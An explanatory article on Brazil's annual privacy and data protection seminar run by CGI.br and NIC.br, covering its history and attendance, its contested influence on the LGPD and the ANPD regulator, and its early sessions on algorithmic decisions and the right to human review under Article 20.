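# Brazil's Seminar on Privacy and Personal Data Protection and its sessions on artificial intelligence

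## What the Seminar is and how it works

The Seminário de Proteção à Privacidade e aos Dados Pessoais (Seminar on the Protection of Privacy and Personal Data, here "the Seminar") is a free annual conference in São Paulo where lawyers, officials, company representatives, campaigners, engineers and academics discuss privacy and data protection. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) and its executive arm, NIC.br, have held it since 2010. CGI.br's *17th Seminar on Privacy and Personal Data Protection* (2026) lists the latest edition for 31 August to 2 September 2026, followed the next day by a separate seminar of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory (OBIA) at the same venue. The Seminar's own programmes have included artificial intelligence since the late 2010s, mostly as a question about personal data.

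Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, dates from August 2018 and sets the rules for using people's personal data. The ANPD, now the National Data Protection Agency, enforces it. In August 2026, the agency fined TikTok R$153.7 million over failings in protecting children's data (ANPD, 2026). The AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, is the proposed general law on artificial intelligence.

CGI.br calls the Seminar "currently the most prominent event in Brazil in this field" and credits it with a significant role in the development of the LGPD. FGV's *CPDP LatAm 2026* (2026), the page of a conference in Rio de Janeiro two and a half weeks before the Seminar, describes that conference as the leading event in Latin America on data governance, privacy and technology. Both claims are organisers' publicity, and they are hard to reconcile because the Rio conference is also in Brazil.

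### CGI.br, NIC.br and the multistakeholder principle

CGI.br draws up strategic guidelines for the use and development of the Internet in Brazil. In May 2023, nine of its seats went to government, four to business, four to the "third sector" of non-profit and civil society organisations, three to the scientific and technical community, and one to an Internet expert, Demi Getschko, who also heads NIC.br. These figures come from *Plantando Sementes* (Pigatto, Aguiar and Bioni, 2023), a history of the Seminar's first ten editions that NIC.br commissioned.

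NIC.br does the practical work. It is a private non-profit body that runs the .br domain, distributes IP numbers, carries out CGI.br's decisions and funds itself entirely from its own activities, according to its *LGPD, inteligência artificial e segurança da informação entram em pauta* (2022). It took over the .br registry on 5 December 2005, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 11 de Dezembro de 2020* (2020).

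Brazilians in this field call the arrangement *multissetorial* ("multistakeholder"), meaning that government, business, civil society and academia all take part in a debate, or even in drafting a law. Pigatto and colleagues tie the term to "rough consensus", the working rule that the parties settle for the closest they can get to full agreement when they can't reach it. Reaching agreement inside CGI.br can be slow. At the December 2020 meeting, during an argument over a statement on a bill about online platforms, Marcos Dantas of the scientific community remarked that CGI.br's mixed membership had long made it hard to pass resolutions.

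The Seminar largely avoids that problem because it makes no decisions. Pigatto and colleagues compare it to the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on Internet policy, where people debate and other bodies decide afterwards.

### How it began

The Seminar's first edition was probably not the first event in Brazil devoted entirely to privacy and personal data, although CGI.br describes it that way on its timeline of the event. In 2005 the e-commerce office of the Ministry of Development, Industry and Foreign Trade, with support from the Ministry of Justice, held an "International Seminar on Personal Data Protection". Speakers compared the American and European approaches and discussed a law that would bind both the public and private sectors, with an independent authority to supervise it. Pigatto and colleagues write that many of the Seminar's later discussions started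 at that meeting.

CGI.br started from a list of ten principles for the Internet, which it began to work out in 2006 and published in 2009. The first is that freedom of expression, individual privacy and respect for human rights must guide the use of the Internet. Getschko told the study's interviewers in 2021 that the Seminar was meant to develop this principle further and to supply material for public policy and Congress.

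Luiz Costa, a federal prosecutor, remembered a more practical origin in consumer protection. Costa took two ideas to CGI.br: a forum on electronic commerce and the Seminar, proposed jointly with Marcel Leonardi, a lawyer and law professor, and Raquel Gatto, then at NIC.br. In Gatto's account, Leonardi presented the idea to CGI.br, which approved it and had NIC.br design the first edition with Leonardi and Costa. These recollections date from eleven years later, but they fit together well enough, because the principle gave CGI.br a reason to accept an outside proposal.

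Leonardi did not want a purely legal event, and CGI.br helped find technical speakers. Gatto recalled that companies were difficult to reach and then suspicious, expecting a "slaughterhouse", though some later thanked the organisers for the chance to explain frankly what they were doing.

The first programme, CGI.br's *Seminário de Proteção à Privacidade e aos Dados Pessoais* (2010), covers 30 September and 1 October 2010. The first day had four sessions, on the right to privacy in Brazil, the balance between security and privacy, children, and electronic commerce. On the second day, Marcia Hoffmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, spoke on the United States, Erick Iriarte on Latin America and Jean-Marc Van Gyseghem of the University of Namur on Europe. Round tables on electronic government and on data protection in the "information society" followed.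 The programme matches Gatto's description of the plan, which was to study other countries' models first and then work out one for Brazil. No session title mentioned algorithms or artificial intelligence. Only two speakers clearly came from business: Ivo Correa of Google Brasil and Leonardo Palhares of Camara e-net, an e-commerce trade association.

### How an edition comes together

A programme committee proposes and develops the subjects and guides the discussions. According to NIC.br in 2022, the committee consists of invited experts, NIC.br's legal team and CGI.br's technical advisers. *Assessoria Jurídica* (2024), a presentation of the work of NIC.br's legal department, lists the Seminar among the department's projects.

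For 2025, CGI.br's *16th Seminar on Privacy and Personal Data Protection* lists eighteen committee members by name only, but other records supply most of the affiliations:

- **Government.** Renata Mielli held the science ministry's seat on CGI.br in the minutes of CGI.br (2024), and James Görgen appears as the industry ministry's alternate in CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 17 de outubro de 2025* (2025). Luanna Roncaratti, also a CGI.br councillor, chaired that October meeting. Costa, who proposed the Seminar in 2010, comes from the federal prosecutors' office.
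- **Third sector.** Bia Barbosa, Bianca Kremer and Rodolfo Avelino have all sat on CGI.br for civil society. Flávio Wagner belongs to the Brazilian chapter of the Internet Society.
- **Academia.** Rafael Evangelista and Tanara Lauschner have represented the scientific community on CGI.br. Caitlin Mulholland teaches at PUC-Rio and Marina Feferbaum at FGV in São Paulo, and Carlos Affonso Souza directs ITS Rio, a research institute on technology and society.
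- **Business.** Nivaldo Cleto held a business seat on CGI.br in 2020 and 2023.

Getschko and Hartmut Glaser, CGI.br's executive secretary, were also on the list, as was Miriam Wimmer, whom Pigatto and colleagues interviewed in 2021 as a director of the ANPD. The 2023 committee list gives Wimmer's affiliation as IDP, a Brazilian teaching and research institute, so Wimmer seems to have served in a personal capacity and not as the regulator's representative.

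The committee grew from eleven members in 2023 to eighteen in 2025. The eleven that CGI.br named in 2023 were mostly outside experts, and none came from a company or trade association. Ten of them were still on the committee in 2025. At least seven of the eight new members were current or recent CGI.br members or alternates. The additions brought in the ministries and one person from business, and they meant that most of the committee now consisted of people who were or had been part of CGI.br.

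Committee members also speak at the seminar and moderate sessions. Mulholland was both a committee member and a keynote speaker in 2023. Costa moderated Kremer's keynote in 2022, according to the programme summary from Cetic.br, NIC.br's statistics centre. Both were on the committee in 2023.

Each edition lasts two or three days, though the 2021 online edition lasted four. Recent editions have had themes. The 2022 themes were AI, information security and the LGPD, covered in five panels and three keynotes. Audiences have some influence on the choice of topics. Gatto, by then head of NIC.br's legal department, explained in NIC.br's *Inscrições abertas para o 14º Seminário de Proteção à Privacidade* (2023) that the organisers had given more room to sensitive data, such as health records, because earlier audiences had asked for it.

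The Seminar is organised into panels, and the organisers mix the speakers on each by sector so that objections and answers to them are heard in the same session. NIC.br's *Alternativas para proteção de dados pessoais na Internet são debatidas* (2015) describes a typical panel, on consent to the use of personal data. Flávia Lefèvre, a CGI.br councillor, moderated. The speakers were a federal prosecutor; Bruno Bioni, a University of São Paulo researcher who later co-wrote *Plantando Sementes*; Palhares of Camara e-net; and Leonardi, who by then worked for Google. Leonardi warned of "consent fatigue", and Palhares agreed that users who must consent to everything will accept whatever appears in front of them. Bioni's answer was to give users privacy preferences they could enforce and to make practices less intrusive.

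Each panel ends with questions and comments from the audience, in the room or online. Entry is free, and NIC.br streams the sessions on YouTube. In recent years, people who followed online could get a certificate of participation, as could those in the hall. Recordings go back to the first edition. Outside partners have sometimes helped. For the 2017 edition, NIC.br (2017) named the federal prosecutors' office in São Paulo, FGV and the Internet Society as partners.

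### Who attends and who speaks

Pigatto and colleagues give attendance and registrations for the first ten editions. Attendance rose from 94 in 2010 to 444 in 2019, and registrations from 224 to 876, though only 51 people came in 2012. The largest increase in attendance was in 2016, when it almost doubled from 162 to 320. Over the decade, about half of those who registered attended. The figures understate demand, because in some years the room filled and the organisers closed registration early. They also leave out most of the online audience, for which the study has only the peak number of simultaneous viewers in four of the years. Those peaks ranged from 70 to 244.

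The event moved online during the pandemic. CGI.br reports more than 1,600 registrations for 2020 and more than 2,600 participants for 2021. These numbers aren't comparable with the 444 people who attended in 2019, because registering for a free webcast takes little effort and "participants" may mean registrations, views or something in between. IDP's *Diretores e Pesquisadores do CEDIS participam, da 12ª Edição do Seminário* (2021) gives the dates of the 2021 edition. CGI.br's pages on the event give no attendance figures for the in-person editions since 2021, so it is unclear whether the growth of the 2010s has continued.

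| Edition | Date | Format or venue | Attended | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 September–1 October 2010 | In person | 94 | 224 |
| 2nd | October 2011 | In person | 111 | 145 |
| 3rd | 2012 | In person | 51 | 98 |
| 4th | 2013 | In person | 126 | 326 |
| 5th | 2014 | In person | 177 | 373 |
| 6th | 15–16 September 2015 | In person | 162 | 316 |
| 7th | Late August 2016 | In person | 320 | 607 |
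| 8th | 18–19 September 2017 | Hotel Blue Tree Morumbi | 320 | 652 |
| 9th | August 2018 | In person | 305 | 746 |
| 10th | 2019 | In person | 444 | 876 |
| 11th | 2020 | Online | – | over 1,600 |
| 12th | 9–12 November 2021 | Online | over 2,600 "participants" | – |
| 13th | 17–18 August 2022 | Frei Caneca convention centre | – | – |
| 14th | 15–17 August 2023 | Amcham Brasil | – | – |
| 15th | 2–3 September 2024 | Hotel Intercontinental | – | – |
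| 16th | 25–27 August 2025 | Rebouças Convention Center | – | – |
| 17th | 31 August–2 September 2026 | Rebouças Convention Center | – | – |

The speakers are a better test of the multistakeholder claim than the audience. Getschko writes in the preface to *Plantando Sementes* that NIC.br's team took care to include a variety of participants when organizing each event. By Pigatto and colleagues' count, 43.1% of panel participants across the first ten editions came from the third sector, 24.2% from academia, 18.6% from government and 14.2% from business.

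All four groups were represented, but unequally. Civil society had three speakers for every one from business, and together with academia it made up two thirds of the total. On CGI.br, the committee behind the event, government held nine of the 21 seats in May 2023, and the third sector and business held four each. Civil society therefore had a much larger share of the Seminar's speakers than of the committee's seats, and government had a much smaller one. The number of business speakers rose from two in 2010 to eight in 2016 and ten in 2018, the year of the LGPD, when the third sector had 21 speakers and government had 11.

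The categories call for some caution because people change jobs. Leonardi, for example, spoke for FGV in 2010 and for Google in 2015. NIC.br is a private non-profit whose staff regularly speak, and counting them as third sector would raise that sector's share. Ten-year totals also do not show who sat on a given panel. The 2015 session on privacy and the Internet of Things had speakers from the communications ministry, a state university, the São Paulo bar association's law school, NIC.br and the federal prosecutors' office, but none from a company that made or sold connected devices.

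## The Seminar's part in the data protection law and the regulator

Brazil's Ministry of Justice was already considering a data protection law when the Seminar first met in September 2010. Raquel Gatto recalled that NIC.br staff were then working on a first draft with Danilo Doneda, a lawyer who soon afterwards spoke at the Seminar for the ministry. They also held a workshop to present the draft's main points and prepare a public consultation. The law and the Seminar developed at the same time, and several of the same people worked on both, so it is hard to tell how much the Seminar influenced the law.

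### From the draft bill to the LGPD

The government held the first public consultation on the draft at the end of 2010 and the second in 2015. In between, officials discussed the text privately. Doneda told Pigatto and colleagues in 2021 that most of the administration opposed the draft and saw it as a mad idea from the consumer protection department. At the Seminar, Doneda revealed everything the ministry's rules allowed, hoping the audience would press the government for progress. Marcel Leonardi remembered scepticism and incomprehension in 2010 and a better prepared public in 2015, when speakers brought ideas from the consultation to the Seminar for discussion.

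Congress passed the Marco Civil, a law on rights and duties online, in 2014, before the data protection law. The bill had been ready for a vote in August 2012 but stalled over net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance whose targets included Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. The government chose the Marco Civil as its response, and some provisions of the data protection draft moved into it, according to Carlos Affonso Souza of ITS Rio. A 2016 decree defined personal data, which the Marco Civil hadn't done, and companies, especially multinationals, objected that consent was their only legal basis for using such data.

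Deputy Orlando Silva, the data protection bill's rapporteur in the lower house, took part in the Seminar in 2016, 2017 and 2018. A rapporteur negotiates a bill's text and presents a version for the vote. After eleven public hearings and two international seminars on the bill, Silva gathered companies, campaigners, officials and academics around one table to go through it article by article. He noticed that they worked harder when they disagreed, because he would decide alone if they did not settle the matter. The 2018 Seminar took place days before the president signed the bill into law as the LGPD on 14 August.

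Souza gave three reasons why the law passed that year: Brazil wanted to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; the European Union's data protection regulation had just taken effect; and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of Facebook users. These explain the timing better than eight years of panels do, though the panels may be why so many people had worked out their positions by then. Flávia Lefèvre, a former CGI.br councillor, found the submissions to the data protection consultations far better than those on telecommunications and credited the Seminar with the difference.

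### How the researchers studied the Seminar

The research association Data Privacy Brasil, which Bruno Bioni directs, carried out the study in two phases. In the first, the team reviewed 132.5 hours of recordings, covering 91 panels and 195 speakers. As a 2021 article by Pigatto and colleagues explains, the team compared what speakers said each year with that year's public debate, which they sampled from the newspapers *Folha de S.Paulo* and *O Estado de S. Paulo*, bills in Congress, and the two consultations. A statement counted as "reactive" if its idea already appeared in any of these sources and as "propositional", or new, if it didn't.

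The second phase consisted of 22 interviews with people who took part in the Seminar. Some covered its history, others covered particular subjects such as the regulator, and others gave the views of regular audience members.

The researchers had expected the Seminar to be mainly a source of new ideas, but their coding did not confirm this. On encryption, for example, new statements outnumbered reactive ones in only two editions, by 10 to 9 in 2010 and by 19 to 16 in 2013. The researchers concluded that the event was valuable because speakers returned to existing ideas and built on them. They call it a "policy space", where people learn about a subject and form an agenda for it.

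They also divide the decade into two phases. Until 2014 the panels dealt mostly with concepts and foreign models, and one session in 2014 was about what personal data are. From 2015 the subjects became more practical and more specific to Brazil, such as how to apply the Marco Civil, what the bills in Congress should contain and which body should enforce them.

The researchers deserve credit for reporting a result less flattering to the Seminar than they had expected. Their finding that the Seminar is a policy space is weaker, because the 2021 article assumes this at the start and then presents it as confirmed. "New" here means only that an idea was missing from two newspapers, the bills and the consultations, so it could still have been common in European law or at other conferences.

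### The claims of influence

Getschko of NIC.br writes in the preface to the study that debates at the Seminar made an important contribution to the LGPD's definition of personal data. The law defines it as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Speakers discussed the question in 2014 and in other years. But the European Union's 1995 data protection directive used almost the same words, and a Brazilian decree of 2016 had a definition two years before the LGPD. Getschko doesn't name a speaker who influenced the bill or a phrase that the bill took from the Seminar. The debates probably helped Brazilians understand and accept a definition that came from Europe.

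Under co-regulation, the state shares the work of making and enforcing rules with the organisations it regulates. A recording of the Seminar's 2010 edition, held eight years before the LGPD, shows the prosecutor Luiz Costa recommending co-regulation as a way to build consensus and reduce tension. Article 50 of the LGPD now encourages organisations that handle personal data to write codes of good practice.

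However, Pigatto and colleagues themselves trace the law's codes, seals and certificates to the United States. An American official presented that approach at the 2012 Seminar, proposing industry codes of conduct that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. The Seminar was therefore one way the idea reached Brazil, but nobody has shown that the drafters took it from the Seminar rather than directly from the American proposals.

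The CNPD, the multistakeholder council that advises the ANPD, can propose guidelines, carry out studies, hold public hearings and report each year on the progress of the national data protection policy. CGI.br has a reserved seat on it. At the 2013 Seminar, someone suggested running the regulator itself on CGI.br's model, an idea already raised in the first consultation. The idea of a multistakeholder body alongside the regulator came up in the second consultation, in 2015. At that year's Seminar, Bioni argued that the regulator couldn't include all the parties it regulated but needed a dialogue with them, and the discussion turned to an advisory council.

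So the Seminar refined a proposal that others had already made in the consultations. When interviewers asked whether the event's format had led to the council's, Doneda said "incidentally, yes", but gave most of the credit to CGI.br itself as the model. Doneda's answer fits the order of events better than Silva's view that the Seminar was fundamental to the council's composition and duties. Fabrício da Mota Alves, a former parliamentary adviser, credited civil society and doubted that a law shaped mainly by business would have included such a council. Leonardi welcomed the CNPD but thought it had too few business seats to cover finance, health, logistics and technology.

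**Silva's consultation rounds.** Pigatto and colleagues write that Silva acknowledged the Seminar as the inspiration for the multistakeholder rounds at the end of the bill's passage. In the printed interview, however, Silva's answer on this point is about CGI.br, whose format "was and continues to be inspiring". Silva had also credited CGI.br's example at the opening of the 2018 Seminar. That remark is good evidence because the person who ran the negotiations made it at the time, though guests at an opening session tend to praise their hosts. It is evidence of how Silva negotiated the law, but reveals little about the law's content.

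Elsewhere in the interview, Silva went much further and credited the Seminars with producing the LGPD, the measure that created the ANPD, and the proposal to make data protection a constitutional right. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the proposal's first signatory, has described its origin differently. According to the transcript in Senado Federal's *108ª Sessão Especial* (2026), Gomes told Brazil's Senate that the proposal came from the idea that liberty requires the protection of personal data, an idea Doneda was among the first in Brazil to defend. Doneda took part in every edition of the Seminar, so both accounts could be true, but his participation alone doesn't show that the proposal came from the Seminar.

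Convention 108 is the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which countries outside Europe can also join. Sophie Kwasny, then head of the Council's data protection unit, came to Brazil for the 2018 Seminar. Bioni recalled that the trip allowed a meeting in Brasília with the foreign minister, who unusually signed the request for observer status in person. Brazil then became an observer on the convention's committee.

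Kwasny confirmed that there were political talks during the visit but put more weight on the government's wish to raise Brazil's international standing. Kwasny said that Brazilian officials had understood the treaty's importance in 2011, but the political will was missing. Bioni also mentioned "enormous other variables". The Seminar probably helped Brazil to make its request for observer status when it did, and this claim has the clearest chain of events of all the claims: an invitation, a journey, a meeting and a request. Observer status is a modest step, though, and doesn't bind a country to the treaty.

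### Was the law "conceived" at the Seminar?

José Gontijo, then CGI.br's coordinator, made the boldest claim in July 2022, describing the LGPD in NIC.br's announcement of that year's edition as "conceived from the debates held at the event". The dates don't support this, because work on the draft began before the first edition and the 2005 ministry seminar had already covered several of the law's main ideas. Pigatto and colleagues, whose study NIC.br commissioned, say they do not mean to establish direct causation between the Seminar and what Brazil achieved in the period. There is a better case for crediting CGI.br and NIC.br as organisations, since NIC.br staff helped with the early draft and, according to Doneda, CGI.br supported both consultations.

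Even the study's more careful conclusions warrant some caution. Bioni, a co-author, was also one of the 22 interviewees, had helped to organise several editions of the Seminar while working at NIC.br, and sat on the CNPD. The study lists Bioni's 2015 remarks among those that foreshadowed the council. All the interviewees had taken part in the Seminar, so the researchers didn't interview anyone who worked on the law but hadn't taken part.

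The interviewers also asked leading questions. They asked several people whether the Seminar had contributed to public support for an independent regulator, and Doneda, Bioni and Silva all said yes. Still, Doneda's answer about the CNPD suggests that interviewees felt free to disagree.

The researchers' best reply to these objections is their dated list of what speakers said at each edition and what happened afterwards. It is based on recordings that anyone can check, rather than on the memories of people who like the event. In 2011, speakers discussed data portability, a person's right to move data from one service to another, which later became part of the LGPD. Speakers brought up encryption in every edition except 2012. They were therefore discussing it well before Brazilian courts blocked WhatsApp in 2015 and 2016 for not handing over encrypted messages. In 2015, Cristine Hoepers of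 NIC.br's security incident centre warned about companies merging databases, as in Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, a concern that became widespread only years later.

Other entries are less convincing. For example, the researchers pair the Supreme Court's consideration of WhatsApp's encryption in 2020 with a 2011 call for private channels of communication. The 2023 study describes the court as having defended encryption in 2020, but the 2021 article mentions only the votes of two justices in an unfinished case. The researchers also drew up the list knowing what had happened since, and they don't say how many predictions failed. An early recording can prove that someone raised an idea in public by a certain date, but showing influence would also require evidence that a legislator or official took it up.

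### The regulator's independence

The regulator has to supervise the government's own use of personal data, and speakers at the Seminar argued for years about whether it would be independent of the government. Erick Iriarte, speaking in 2010 for LACTLD, an association of Latin American domain registries, warned that no country in the region had an independent authority. Governments, including those of Peru and Argentina, kept their authorities under the executive. In 2011 Fatima Cambronero described the Argentine case in more detail.

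Later speakers discussed the regulator's cost and powers. In 2015 Cristiano Heckert of CGI.br argued that it could start with a minimal structure, which would cost little compared with the investment Brazil was losing. In 2018 companies worried about a regulator with "superpowers", and Thiago Camargo of the science ministry told the audience to expect a presidential veto of an independent authority, which came days later.

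The ANPD's president, Ortunho Junior (2026), gives the dates of the legal steps up to 2025 in *La experiencia de la ANPD en materia de protección del datos personales*. The last row of the table comes from the Senado Federal transcript.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2018 | Law 13.709 | The LGPD becomes law |
| 8 July 2019 | Law 13.853 | Creates the ANPD |
| 26 August 2020 | Decree 10.474 | Sets out its structure |
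| 6 November 2020 | Appointments | The first board takes shape |
| 10 February 2022 | Constitutional Amendment 115 | Makes data protection a fundamental right |
| 25 October 2022 | Law 14.460 | Makes the ANPD a special autarchy |
| 17 September 2025 | Provisional Measure 1.317 | Turns it into a regulatory agency |
| 2026 | Law 15.352 | Converts the authority into an agency by ordinary law |

In 2020 the ANPD started work as part of the direct federal administration, the arrangement Iriarte had warned about. Doneda called it a "second class" authority in 2021 because it lacked independence. Ten years of warnings at the Seminar had not prevented this, even though most participants had come to agree that the authority should be independent. Silva said this was because the people who debate a law are not the only ones who decide on it. Miriam Wimmer, by then an ANPD director, pointed to negotiations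 in Congress, in the ministries that control the budget and in the Presidency. The law did allow for a later review of the ANPD's legal status.

The first change came in 2022, when the ANPD became an autarchy, a public body with its own legal personality outside the ministries. NIC.br had put the regulator's "legal restructuring" on the Seminar's agenda for that August, but the government had already begun the change by provisional measure in June, so the panel could only comment on it.

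The second change had much to do with protecting children online. On 17 September 2025, the day of the provisional measure, a new law on the subject also appeared, with a decree putting the ANPD in charge of enforcing it. Ortunho Junior told the Senate in August 2026 that the agency had gained staff, structure and a budget better matched to its new duties. At the same session, Victor Oliveira Fernandes, the Justice Ministry's secretary for digital rights, said Law 15.352 had given it autonomy in its decisions, technical independence and budgetary capacity. This is the government's description of its own reform, and cases against government bodies will be a better test. The agency is also preparing for a central role under the AI bill.

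Iriarte's 2010 warning was accurate, and speakers at the Seminar kept raising the issue for over a decade. The regulator's status changed only when the government and Congress had their own reasons to change it.

Among the ANPD's directors, Wimmer has the best documented link to the Seminar. Wimmer spoke there in 2019 for the science ministry, presenting Brazil's strategy for digital transformation. Wimmer joined the ANPD's board in 2020 and was still a director in August 2026. In the 2021 interview, Wimmer described the Seminar as a sounding board where people test their positions in public, and remembered hearing rival models for the ANPD there in 2018. Wimmer also explained why a regulator might want such a place, saying that the ANPD had a small staff and couldn't understand by itself how the LGPD affected every sector.

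The ANPD also collects outside views formally. By January 2026 it had held 15 calls for input and eight public consultations and hearings, according to Ortunho Junior. Directors can hear objections early and in person at the Seminar, but the ANPD has no duty to answer them.

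## Early sessions on algorithms and automated decisions, 2016 to 2021

The Seminar first approached artificial intelligence through the algorithms that companies and public bodies were using to judge people. An automated decision is one that software makes alone from someone's personal data, such as when a scoring model rejects a loan application. The subject first had its own panel in 2016, and artificial intelligence first appeared in a session title in 2018. At first, speakers treated automated decisions as another reason to pass the data protection bill then before Congress.

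### Algorithms and credit scores

The 2016 panel was titled "Algorithm, automated decisions and privacy: weakening or strengthening of fundamental rights?". At that year's seminar, Alexandre Pacheco, who teaches law at FGV, defined an algorithm as a sequence that describes how to solve a problem or carry out a task.

According to Monteiro (2016), in *Internet governance in September 2016*, the panel's main worry was that automated decisions could discriminate or violate fundamental rights, especially in credit, job offers, criminal investigations and health insurance. Speakers wanted more openness about the logic behind the processing, but companies' intellectual property rights were an obstacle. Monteiro, a law professor who spoke on another panel that year, doesn't say who made which argument.

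A later session dealt with data mining and credit. Scoring models give each consumer points based on their estimated risk of default, often using data from brokers. Companies that used the models argued that the data kept the market healthy while credit was expanding and many households had too much debt. Critics replied that a wrong entry can do real harm and that consumers had too few ways to prevent it.

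The remedies Monteiro describes start before a score is calculated. Lenders would need consent or a legitimate interest that passed a proportionality test, and they could use the data only for specified purposes. They couldn't use some data at all, such as sensitive data. Consumers could have data corrected, and algorithms would be more transparent. The remedies don't include human review of refusals.

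The LGPD later adopted much of this, but it also let companies use personal data for "the protection of credit", a separate legal basis that needs no consent. The session also covered the *Cadastro Positivo*, a register of people's payment histories. As Pigatto and colleagues point out, in 2016 companies needed a person's consent before adding them to the register, but a 2019 change made inclusion automatic.

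In 2017 NIC.br listed algorithms and discrimination first among the themes when it announced the seminar. Two sessions dealt with algorithms, one on their governance and discrimination and the other on human rights. Vanessa Butalla of Serasa, a credit bureau that sells scores, told the audience that people needed to know which data went into a score, where the data came from and what they were for, and needed a way to correct them.

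This was a limited concession. In 2014 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had allowed lenders to use scores without consent and to keep the formula secret, provided that they told consumers who asked which personal data and sources they had used. Butalla's list, as the 2023 study records it, also covers only the data, not the weight a model gives to each item. People with accurate records can still be refused a loan because of those weights.

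At the same edition, Carlos Affonso Souza of ITS Rio said that algorithms depend on better and better databases to improve their results, and that people were asking them questions humans couldn't answer. If so, a person reviewing the output may have nothing to check it against.

### Ethics, profiling and facial recognition

The 2018 edition had a keynote on "data ethics for an Artificial Intelligence at the service of society" and a panel on behavioural profiles and how far companies and governments may go in using data to sort people into layers, segments and categories. Under Article 12, the LGPD can apply to data used to build an identified person's behavioural profile.

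In 2019 three sessions dealt with algorithms and automated decisions: "Beyond control: reinventing privacy law for the algorithmic economy", a panel on facial recognition, and a panel on algorithms, AI and data protection. Dennis Hirsch of Ohio State University probably gave the talk on privacy law, since he defined privacy that year as control over what to share and how.

The news site Informe Manaus reported on Hirsch's examples. In one, a father in Minneapolis complained to a shop that it was sending his teenage daughter advertisements aimed at pregnant women, then apologised days later when she turned out to be pregnant. The shop had inferred the pregnancy from patterns in its data. Control over what one shares offers little protection in such a case, because the daughter had never disclosed her pregnancy.

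Hirsch's other main example, on discrimination, was an algorithm Amazon developed to assess CVs. Amazon trained it on the CVs of its own employees. Most of them were men, as is usual in technology, so the program learned criteria that put women at a disadvantage, which could happen without anyone intending it. Hirsch also warned that Brazil's regulator would lack the resources to monitor such systems, and suggested that non-governmental organisations could help.

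Foreign speakers that year praised the LGPD for making non-discrimination a principle of data processing, which they found missing from the European regulation. Pigatto and colleagues also record the objection that general data protection laws are hard to apply to big data because they don't cover the use of data for algorithmic predictions. The two views are compatible, since a non-discrimination principle is useful only if someone can detect when a model discriminates.

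Monteiro, by then teaching at Data Privacy Brasil, thought the key problem was that people didn't know how these systems worked. His solution was a right to explanation, which would give citizens intelligible information about how a company had processed their data so they could understand a decision about them and work out how to respond.

Miriam Wimmer, then at the science ministry, called the algorithm a black box when describing the risks of machine learning. Informe Manaus reported that Wimmer wanted developers to design AI systems around values, assess impacts and risks beforehand, and collect as little training data as possible. Wimmer also wanted the people affected by a system to help monitor it throughout its life, which went well beyond an individual's right to challenge a decision.

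The facial recognition panel was the Seminar's first on that technology. Pigatto and colleagues note that its use grew considerably in 2020, especially to control access to buildings during the pandemic, and that a British court ruled against police use of it the same year.

Their study ends with the 2019 edition, but their interviews from 2021 give some idea of how participants saw AI during the two online years. Raquel Gatto said that from 2018 the organisers had tried to bring the new national agendas on AI and connected devices into the programme. Adriano Cansian, a computer security specialist at São Paulo State University, named AI as one of several threats to human existence. He expected that future generations would have to decide who owns an AI and whether it has a right to "life". The panels of the 2010s had dealt with more immediate matters, such as decisions about loans.

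### Article 20 of the LGPD

Article 20 is the part of the LGPD that deals directly with automated decisions. It covers decisions that an organisation takes solely by automated processing of personal data and that affect the person's interests, including those that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. It works in three steps:

1. The person may ask for a review of the decision.
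2. On request, the organisation must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade and industrial secrets.
3. If the organisation withholds that information because of secrecy, the ANPD may carry out an audit to look for discrimination.

The dispute has been over whether a human must carry out the review. The law of August 2018 required review "by a natural person". On 27 December 2018 the government deleted those words through Provisional Measure 869, a decree that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. Congress approved the measure in 2019 but added a paragraph that restored human review. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019, and Congress let the veto stand.

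The LGPD took effect only in September 2020. The right to a human reviewer therefore disappeared before anyone could use it.

Suppose Ana, who makes deliveries and is often paid in cash, asks a bank for R$10,000 to repair a van. The bank's model gives her 480 points, the minimum is 500, and the system refuses the loan within seconds, partly because of an unpaid telephone bill that belongs to someone else with the same name.

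| What Ana could demand | 2018 wording | Text in force |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the telephone record | Yes | Yes |
| Review of the refusal | Yes, by a human being | Yes, but software may do it |
| The criteria and procedures | Yes, except for trade secrets | Yes, except for trade secrets |
| The loan itself | No | No |

If the bank corrects the record and reruns the model, the score might rise to 495. Under the text in force, that counts as a review and the bank can stop there. Under the 2018 wording, an employee would have had to look at the case. The employee might have accepted Ana's bank statements as proof of income that the model undercounted, or might have confirmed the refusal.

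Ana may never learn how many points she lost for the missing payroll record, because the bank can treat the weights as a trade secret. If it does, the ANPD could audit the model for discrimination but has no duty to do so. Organisers of a workshop on the right to review noted that the provisional measure did not specify how the ANPD would carry out such audits. The workshop's report is in NIC.br's archive.

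Sérgio Amadeu of CGI.br raised the problem of secret algorithms in Congress in April 2019, while the provisional measure was still under discussion. In slides published by the lower house (Câmara dos Deputados, 2019), Amadeu listed the reasons companies give for keeping algorithms closed: trade secrets, intellectual property and the protection of their operations. Amadeu also asked how democracy could survive if the state started using opaque machine learning. One example was COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

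### Should a human have to review the decision?

Bolsonaro argued in his veto message that requiring human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. He said it would also interfere with credit risk analysis, reduce the supply of consumer credit, and affect inflation and monetary policy.

The cost is real for a lender that makes thousands of small decisions a day. But the paragraph that Bolsonaro vetoed partly met this objection by leaving the details to the ANPD, which would have had to consider the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its processing. The regulator could have asked less of a start-up than of a large bank. Bolsonaro's message did not explain why this flexibility was not enough. Its warning about inflation also looks exaggerated, since only people who asked for a review would have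 received one.

A better objection is that human review may achieve little. An employee who sees only the score and has to justify departing from it will usually confirm it. Humans also have prejudices, and a model at least applies the same rule to everyone. Souza's remark about questions that humans can't answer also supports this objection.

Supporters of human review can reply that running the same model again on the same data will normally produce the same answer, so a right to automated review is almost useless unless the data were wrong. A person can consider facts the model never received, as in Ana's case, and can be held responsible for the result. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to human intervention in many such decisions, and lending there has continued.

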